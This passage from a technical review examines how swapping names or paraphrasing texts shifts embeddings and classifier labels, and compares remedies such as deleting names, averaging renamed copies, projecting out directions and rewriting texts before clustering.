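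Edits that changed one attribute flipped the label in 0.58 per cent of cases for FinBERT, a BERT classifier trained on financial text. They flipped it in 3.99 per cent of cases for FinMA and 6.05 per cent for FinGPT, two text-generating models that answer a written question. The paper also lists two other classifiers with rates of 0.60 per cent, but this is probably an error, because two different networks are unlikely to match each other to two decimals in every category, as these do.

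The gap between FinBERT and the generating models fits the idea that labelled training can teach a classifier to disregard irrelevant words, but this support is weak because the models also differ in size, design and training data. Some of the edits also change the meaning. For example, Hadj Kacem and colleagues list a substitution that turns "CEO" into "Assistant", which could well change how good or bad a piece of company news is.

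### Frozen embeddings and reworded texts

The best evidence on frozen-embedding classifiers comes from rewording texts rather than swapping names. In the paraphrasing benchmark PTEB, Frank and Afli tested classification on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions that the classifier must sort into 77 kinds of request.

| Embedding model | Original accuracy | Paraphrased | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
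| EmbeddingGemma | 85.83 | 81.16 | −4.67 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 93.66 | 87.86 | −5.80 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 92.85 | 86.77 | −6.08 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 90.99 | 84.90 | −6.09 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 92.23 | 85.90 | −6.33 |

The average loss was 5.79 points, and the standard deviation between sets of paraphrases was below 0.5 for every model. For all-mpnet-base-v2, the share of wrong answers rose from 7.8 to 14.1 per cent.

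These accuracies also limit how many labels could have flipped. For all-mpnet-base-v2, they differ by 6.33 percentage points, so at least 6.33 per cent of the labels changed. The classifier was right both times for at least 92.23 + 85.90 − 100 = 78.13 per cent of the questions, and those kept their labels. So between 6 and 22 per cent of the labels flipped.

Classification lost more points than any other English task in PTEB, while clustering lost only 3.09. But the two scores are on different scales and start from different levels. Relative to the original scores, the average losses were similar, at 6.4 per cent for classification and 6.6 per cent for clustering, so the larger point loss does not by itself contradict the idea that labels protect a classifier. However, a classifier can learn to ignore only the kinds of variation that its training examples contain. If these are all in customers'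 own words, they provide little information about which directions in the embedding space a paraphrase will affect.

Frank and Afli suspect that classifiers depend heavily on keywords, which paraphrasing removes. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and another of their results doesn't fit it well. On a multilingual set of Amazon reviews, classifiers had to recognise statements about things that did not happen, such as "I wish I would have loved this one". Words like "wish" should be especially important for this task, yet the average loss was only 3.24 points.

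The number of classes may matter more. With 77 classes, each class k has its own score w_k·x + b_k, and the highest score decides the label. An edit that shifts the embedding by δ moves class j ahead of class k if (w_j − w_k)·δ exceeds k's original lead over j. Any of the 76 other classes could overtake k, so shifts in many more directions can change the label than with two classes. Some of the 77 request types are also very similar, and a paraphrase could blur the difference between them even for a human reader.

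Frank and Afli's second benchmark, HTEB, covers three English classification sets and 11 embedding models. The table gives the change in accuracy, averaged over HTEB's eight kinds of edit.

| Task | Average change | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (things that did not happen) | −3.0 | 1.0 (all-mpnet-base-v2) | 4.4 (Stella) |
| Voice assistant commands | −7.3 | 1.7 (Llama-Nemotron) | 15.1 (Stella) |
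| Banking77 | −10.5 | 4.6 (Llama-Nemotron) | 19.7 (Stella) |

As with clustering, translation explains much of the loss. On Banking77, four English-only models lost between 14 and 20 points, while Qwen3 lost 5.0, slightly less than it lost from paraphrasing alone in PTEB. The small loss of all-mpnet-base-v2 on the Amazon reviews may not mean that its embeddings are stable. If most of the reviews belong to one of the two classes, a classifier can reach high accuracy by choosing that class whenever the embedding is uninformative.

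HTEB also includes a sentiment task on Hindi social media posts, where the edits had little effect on accuracy. It fell from 87.35 to 85.91 per cent for Qwen3 and from 84.42 to 83.05 for F2LLM, and rose from 70.26 to 73.32 for Jina's model. Translation may have hidden some of the damage, because a model that handles Hindi poorly can gain accuracy when the text is translated into Spanish or French. Results for isiZulu news were similar, with small gains and small losses. Even so, by the same calculation as before, anywhere from 1 to 27 per cent of Qwen3's labels for the Hindi posts could have flipped.

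### Which study measured what

The table sets out which of the four measurements each study made.

| Study | Edit | System | Score change | Label flips | Accuracy | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhakaran and colleagues | names of public figures | neural classifiers, type not given | yes | toxicity only | no | average score for each name |
| Elbouanani and colleagues | politicians' names | prompted language models | no | yes, as entropy | yes | average sentiment by political group |
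| Nakagawa and colleagues | company name added | prompted language models | yes, in whole points | no | no | by type of company |
| Hadj Kacem and colleagues | words for gender, race and body | fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models | yes | yes | no | only by type of word |
| Frank and Afli, both benchmarks | paraphrases and other rewording | frozen-embedding classifiers | no | no | yes | no |

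No study in the table directly tests the original conjecture about sentiment labels, because the studies that change names don't use frozen embeddings and the benchmarks that do use them don't isolate the effect of names.

A direct test would be easy because a linear classifier's weights can be inspected. A researcher would train the classifier on ordinary reviews, embed new reviews before and after a name swap, and calculate w·δ, the change in each review's score. Comparing this change with the original score shows whether the label flips and, if not, how far the new score is from the boundary. The average of w·δ for each group of names would show whether the classifier favours that group. If the average is near zero but the values vary widely, the swaps cause scattered errors in both directions. If the average is well below zero, reviews that mention those names generally get lower scores,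 even if few are close enough to the boundary to change label.

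## Ways to reduce the effect, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to delete names before embedding the text. Manchanda and Shivaswamy used a short prompt that told language models to remove the names of people, places and organisations but keep pronouns and landmarks such as the Eiffel Tower. In early trials, conventional name-recognition software was less accurate than the language models.

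### Deleting the names

On the 50 story triplets, deletion raised the AUC for gte-large from 0.206 to 0.955, and all 19 models reached at least 0.797. With the msmarco model, the cosine similarity between the cold drink story and its retelling rose from 0.58 to 0.80, while the similarity between the cold drink story and the different story fell from 0.69 to 0.47.

Names and plot conflicted by design in the triplets, so a large gain was almost guaranteed. Two other tasks used ordinary texts. In the first, Manchanda and Shivaswamy scored 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles by their highest cosine similarity to any of ten human-written summaries of the same article, then correlated these scores with human ratings. The second task was to recognise paraphrases among 608 sentence pairs, all chosen because they contained a person's name.

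| Model | Triplets (AUC) | Summaries (rank correlation) | Paraphrases (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gte-large | 0.206 → 0.955 | 0.351 → 0.338 | 0.749 → 0.792 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.233 → 0.934 | 0.262 → 0.344 | 0.793 → 0.804 |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | 0.247 → 0.932 | 0.245 → 0.327 | 0.736 → 0.781 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.114 → 0.980 | 0.366 → 0.382 | 0.771 → 0.804 |
| Gemini | 0.584 → 0.996 | 0.381 → 0.390 | 0.828 → 0.829 |
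| voyage-3-lite | 0.134 → 0.898 | 0.359 → 0.322 | 0.738 → 0.761 |

Agreement with the human summary ratings rose for 17 of the 19 models and fell for gte-large and voyage-3-lite. On average, the six models that started above 0.35 gained nothing, while the 13 weaker ones gained about 0.06. Five models, including Gemini, got worse on a second measure, Pearson correlation. One possible reason is that naming the wrong person makes a summary worse, and an embedding without names can't reflect that error.

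All 19 models got better at recognising paraphrases, by 0.03 on average. The gain would be smaller in a collection where many texts contain no names.

The modest gains on summaries and paraphrases are probably a better guide to ordinary collections than the triplet results are. They are also consistent with Tran and Dinh's result in the story competition, where placeholders helped only one of four models.

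### Errors, grammar and placeholders

Manchanda and Shivaswamy note that two texts that differ only in their names have a cosine similarity of 1 once the names are deleted. This holds only if the program deletes every name and nothing else. Their list of replacement names includes Hunter, Summer and Poppy, which are also ordinary words. If the program deletes "Elena" from one copy of a story but misses "Summer" in the other, the copies still differ, and the first is also ungrammatical.

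A language model also doesn't always delete the same words. The researchers ran the anonymisation twice, and the msmarco model's triplet AUC differed by at least 0.04 between the two runs (standard error 0.022).

Deleting names leaves fragments such as "and are two mighty rivers", but this seems to do little harm to the embeddings. The researchers also tested the triplets with the same names in all three texts, which keeps the grammar intact. For 14 of the 19 models, deletion did slightly better than using the same names.

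More seriously, removing names hides who did what. Without the names in "Alice lent Bob a significant sum", a reader can't tell which of them was the lender. Placeholders such as "CHAR_A" and "CHAR_B" keep the two apart, but the labels depend on the order in which the characters appear. In one triplet, the story introduces a lawyer before his client, while the retelling introduces the client first, so the lawyer would be CHAR_A in the story and CHAR_B in the retelling.

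Manchanda and Shivaswamy compared deletion with placeholders on ten triplets and 14 models. Deletion scored higher for nine models and placeholders for three, with two ties. They recommend deletion, partly because the embedding depends on which placeholder the analyst picks. But the evidence is too weak to prefer either method. Ten triplets give only 100 combinations of a matching and a non-matching pair, so a difference of 0.02 comes from two combinations. Deletion led by 0.08 for msmarco, and no other model had a difference above 0.03.

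An analyst could also replace the names in every text with the same ordinary ones, so the first woman is always Anna and the first man always David. This needs only one embedding per text, and the sentences still read normally. The triplet run that used the same names in all three texts is evidence that this can work.

All these methods are harmful when the user needs to know who a text is about. Manchanda and Shivaswamy suggest removing only the names that don't matter for the task, but someone has to decide which those are. An analyst could also store two vectors for each document, one with names for searching and one without names for grouping by theme. This doubles the embedding computation and storage.

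### Exchanging names between documents

Swapping names between documents keeps the grammar intact and each name as common in the collection as before. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* uses this method for privacy, to stop language models from identifying a company in an earnings call and using information about its later history.

The study divided 35 calls from early 2018 into 1,819 passages. It first replaced company names, executives' names and web addresses with placeholders. Other details can still identify a company. In an example from a different call, many language models recognised the chip maker AMD from the combination of "Financial Analyst Day", "May 6" and "New York". The study therefore also swapped the remaining names of organisations and products between passages from different companies in the same cluster.

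In the passages chosen for swapping, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right company 93.4 per cent of the time before the swap and 60.2 per cent afterwards. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.8 to 56.4 per cent. Even before the swap, a placeholder had replaced the company's own name, yet the models still identified the company about nine times in ten. An embedding of such a passage may likewise still reflect which company is speaking.

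The method ran out of valid exchanges after 30 to 40 pairs, about 4 per cent of the passages. It also depends on finding every name. In one passage, the program replaced "Cache Coherent Interconnect for Accelerators" with another firm's product but missed the abbreviation CCIX, so CCIX now appears as another name for that product. The edited passages contain false statements, which is acceptable for computing a vector but not for later readers.

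The study embedded the edited passages only to calculate one overall figure for how well the collection still fitted its original clusters. With so few passages changed, that figure would almost always stay close to 1.

If an analyst wants clusters based on plot, exchanging names would break up clusters that had formed around a series, but the scattered names would still make the other clusters less distinct.

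### Averaging over many names

Averaging reduces the variation in a document's embedding that comes from the choice of names. The analyst makes K copies of the document, gives each a new random set of names, embeds them all and keeps only the average vector.

Let m be the average vector over all possible renamings of the text. The vector of copy i is then m + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the part that depends on the names in that copy. These parts average to zero over all renamings. The average of the K copies is

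m + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_K) / K.

If the analyst draws the names independently, the name-specific parts partly cancel out. The expected squared length of what remains is 1/K of what it was for a single copy. Suppose that two single copies have an average cosine of c. If two analysts each average K copies of the same text with their own random names, the cosine between their results is approximately

c / (c + (1 − c)/K).

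The table applies this to all-mpnet-base-v2, where c was 0.774 for film summaries.

| Copies per summary | Embeddings for 10,000 summaries | Expected cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.774 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 0.945 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 200,000 | 0.986 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.997 | 0.08 |

The first few copies help most. After that, halving the distance takes about four times as many embeddings. The analyst still stores only one vector per document, but must repeat the procedure for every new document before adding it to the collection.

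These figures come from the formula, not from an experiment. Manchanda and Shivaswamy's 20 versions of each summary would allow a direct check. Averaging their embeddings in two groups of ten should give two vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.97.

Averaging can't remove the effect of what all the names on the list have in common. If they are all Spanish, every summary's embedding will move a little towards texts about Spain. This should hardly affect the clusters if all the documents move in roughly the same way. Averaging depends less on the choice of any one name than giving every text the same names does, but it takes K times as much computation.

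### Training a model to ignore edits

Training can make the vectors themselves less sensitive, so nobody has to edit the texts at the time of use. *CDAE* (Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) adds to an unchanged BERT model a small network that compresses BERT's averaged vector from 768 numbers to 128.

They trained the network on short sentences and damaged copies of them. To make each copy, a program took 70 per cent of the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and either replaced them with supposed synonyms, deleted them or masked them. One training goal was contrastive, with a sentence and its damaged copy as the matching pair. The other was to rebuild BERT's original vector for the undamaged sentence from the compressed vector of the damaged one, which discourages the network from discarding too much information.

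The main test checked whether each of 3,000 damaged sentences was closest, by cosine similarity, to its own original among all 3,000 originals. The table shows how often it was when the damage affected 90 per cent of the content words.

| Edit | CDAE | SimCSE (the next best model) |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 91% | 84% |
| Masked words | 66% | 16% |
| Deleted words | 47% | 13% |

The result varied little between training runs. Heydari and colleagues trained the network six times from scratch, and the standard deviation of these success rates was never more than about 1.2 percentage points.

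But the advantage appears mainly where the edits no longer preserve meaning. When the program replaced up to 30 per cent of the content words with synonyms, all the models found the right sentence almost every time. With light masking, SimCSE had slightly higher cosines than CDAE. Sentence-BERT's cosine fell to about 0.26 when the program deleted 90 per cent of the content words. Heydari and colleagues count this as instability, but a sentence that has lost nearly all its content words has also lost most of its meaning, so a large shift in its embedding seems right.

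The training could therefore erase distinctions that matter. Its synonyms come from WordNet, and Chiang and Lee found that most of the replacements an attack program took from WordNet had the wrong sense. The program may also sometimes delete "not", which standard taggers class as an adverb, and so teach the network that a sentence and its negation belong together. Finding a sentence among 3,000 mostly unrelated ones wouldn't reveal this problem. Heydari and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test clustering, classification or any other use of the vectors.

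The same method could train the network on copies with changed names instead of damaged copies. The network should then respond less to names, but it would be worse at finding a page about a particular person. The embedding model stays unchanged, so the analyst could keep the original vectors for those searches.

If the model accepts instructions, the analyst can take the easier route of asking it to embed the plot regardless of names. The analyst would then have to measure whether the instruction makes any difference, and embed the whole collection again for each new wording of the instruction.

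### Removing directions from the vectors

If unwanted information lies along a known direction in the embedding space, a simple calculation removes it. Let v be a vector of length 1 in that direction. The corrected embedding is

x′ = x − (x·v)v.

Removing a direction v from the embeddings gives all documents the same value, zero, along v. For two groups of texts, one way to find v is to subtract one group's average vector from the other's. *The Medium Is Not the Message* illustrates the benefit with senators' tweets and summaries of bills from the US Congress. Before the correction, some clusters consisted mainly of texts from one source. Afterwards, the clusters mixed the two sources more evenly and still kept to a subject, such as immigration. The correction takes little compute because it works on finished embeddings.

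*Null It Out* (2020) introduced a method that removes directions from embeddings one at a time. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection based on group averages worked about as well for removing gender information from word embeddings. A linear classifier's accuracy at recognising gender fell from 100 per cent to 34.18 per cent, about chance level for three equally common classes. A non-linear classifier still reached 81.6 per cent, showing that much of the gender information remained in non-linear form.

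How much the remaining information matters depends on the program that uses the vectors. In the same study, k-means clusters of male and female words barely matched gender after the projection (V-measure of 0.53 out of 100). Removing one direction may be enough for k-means or a linear classifier. UMAP and HDBSCAN can follow curved structures, so they might still detect some of what is left.

Names are harder to remove than gender or source because there are thousands of them. An analyst could isolate the movement caused by names by subtracting the embedding of one renamed copy of a summary from that of another. Repeating this for many summaries would show whether most of the movement lies in a few directions. It may not, because drawing all the replacement names from one country removed less than a fifth of the movement. Removing only the directions for national origin would therefore probably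 leave most of it. Removing hundreds of directions would also remove much of the information about the plot.

### Rewriting texts before clustering

Deleting names leaves differences in wording, style and length. A language model can reduce these by rewriting every text in a common form before it is embedded. Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026) did this in *The GDN-CC Dataset* with answers to the Grand Débat National, a national consultation the French government held in 2019.

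Their procedure first splits each answer into single-topic units, then marks which parts are observations, proposals or reasons. Finally, it rewrites each unit in a uniform style, adding any context needed to understand it alone. Five annotators with a background in political science produced corrected examples. The researchers used these to train small language models, which then processed about 240,000 answers.

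They clustered the texts with UMAP and HDBSCAN and measured the result by the silhouette score. For one document, let a be its average distance to the other documents in its cluster and b its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

which is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart. The average silhouette rose from 0.46 for the units in people's own words to 0.59 for the rewritten ones. The Davies–Bouldin score, which is lower for better-separated clusters, fell only from 0.48 to 0.46.

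Uniform style could make clusters more compact without making them more meaningful, so Lequeu and colleagues also used a language model to compare pairs of texts from the same cluster. It rated the pair from the rewritten clusters more coherent 91 per cent of the time. As a control, they showed the model only the original wording, with the texts grouped by either their original or their rewritten versions. It still chose the pair grouped by the rewritten versions 90 per cent of the time. The smoother style of the rewritten texts therefore can't explain the model's choices, though they could reflect other biases.

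The main danger is that rewriting adds things that weren't in the original. In a sample of 100 early rewrites that annotators had corrected, 72 per cent of the errors were added analysis or conclusions. Training on the corrected examples helped a great deal. GPT-4.1 added such material in 19 per cent of its rewrites, and the trained Gemma model in only 2 per cent, though the Gemma model still misread or oversimplified the original in 12 per cent of cases. Lequeu and colleagues also warn that a standard style can remove the feeling, nuance and personal voice of a contribution.

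Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchStudio-Idea*, wanted to group 1,891 machine-learning papers by research strategy rather than subject. They had a language model describe each paper's strategy and then rewrite the description without technical nouns. The rewritten description of a speech synthesis paper, for example, refers to transferring a method "from one data modality to another". They then clustered the embeddings of the rewritten descriptions using HDBSCAN with different minimum cluster sizes.

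| Text | Minimum size | Clusters | Unclustered | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original descriptions | 10 | 35 | 35.7% | 0.586 |
| Abstract rewrites | 10 | 31 | 47.7% | 0.584 |
| Original descriptions | 15 | 2 | 0% | 0.884 |
| Abstract rewrites | 15 | 19 | 39.7% | 0.527 |

With a minimum cluster size of 10, rewriting the descriptions left about 230 more papers without a cluster and didn't improve the silhouette score. With a minimum of 15, the original descriptions formed only two huge clusters, roughly engineering and theory. These had by far the best silhouette score and included every paper, but they were useless for finding strategies. The rewritten descriptions still formed 19 clusters at 15 and 12 at 25.

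Zhao and colleagues therefore preferred the rewrites for their stability. They argue that most unclustered papers combine several strategies and so lie between clusters. This is plausible, but it doesn't help a user who needs to assign every paper to a group. They used the same random seed for every UMAP run, and a different seed might have changed the point at which the original descriptions collapsed.

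### A test for a particular collection

An analyst can find out whether names affect a particular set of clusters with a fairly simple procedure.

1. Cluster the original embeddings ten times, using a different random seed each time.
2. Give every document new names, embed the edited collection and cluster it. Do this ten times, with new names and a new seed each time.
3. For every pair of runs, match the clusters and count the documents whose cluster differs. With HDBSCAN, treat "no cluster" as a cluster of its own.
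4. Compare the average count for the 45 pairs of original runs with the average for the 100 pairs that consist of one original and one edited run.

When clusters are unstable, the difference between the two averages understates the effect of names, because some documents that the names would have moved change cluster anyway. If a new seed alone moves 28 per cent of documents and the names independently move 10 per cent, about 35 per cent move in total (1 − 0.72 × 0.90), so the difference is seven points rather than ten. With k-means, the analyst can avoid this problem by keeping the original centres fixed and counting the documents that change cluster, because no seed is involved. The analyst can count changed labels from a trained sentiment classifier in the same way, as long as they don't retrain it.

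The test can also compare remedies, but a low count of changes isn't enough to choose one. If a program deletes all names correctly, the original and edited texts become identical, and any extra changes come only from names it missed. Deleting every word would also pass the test, so the analyst needs a sample of hand-sorted documents to check that the clusters still match the distinctions the user cares about.
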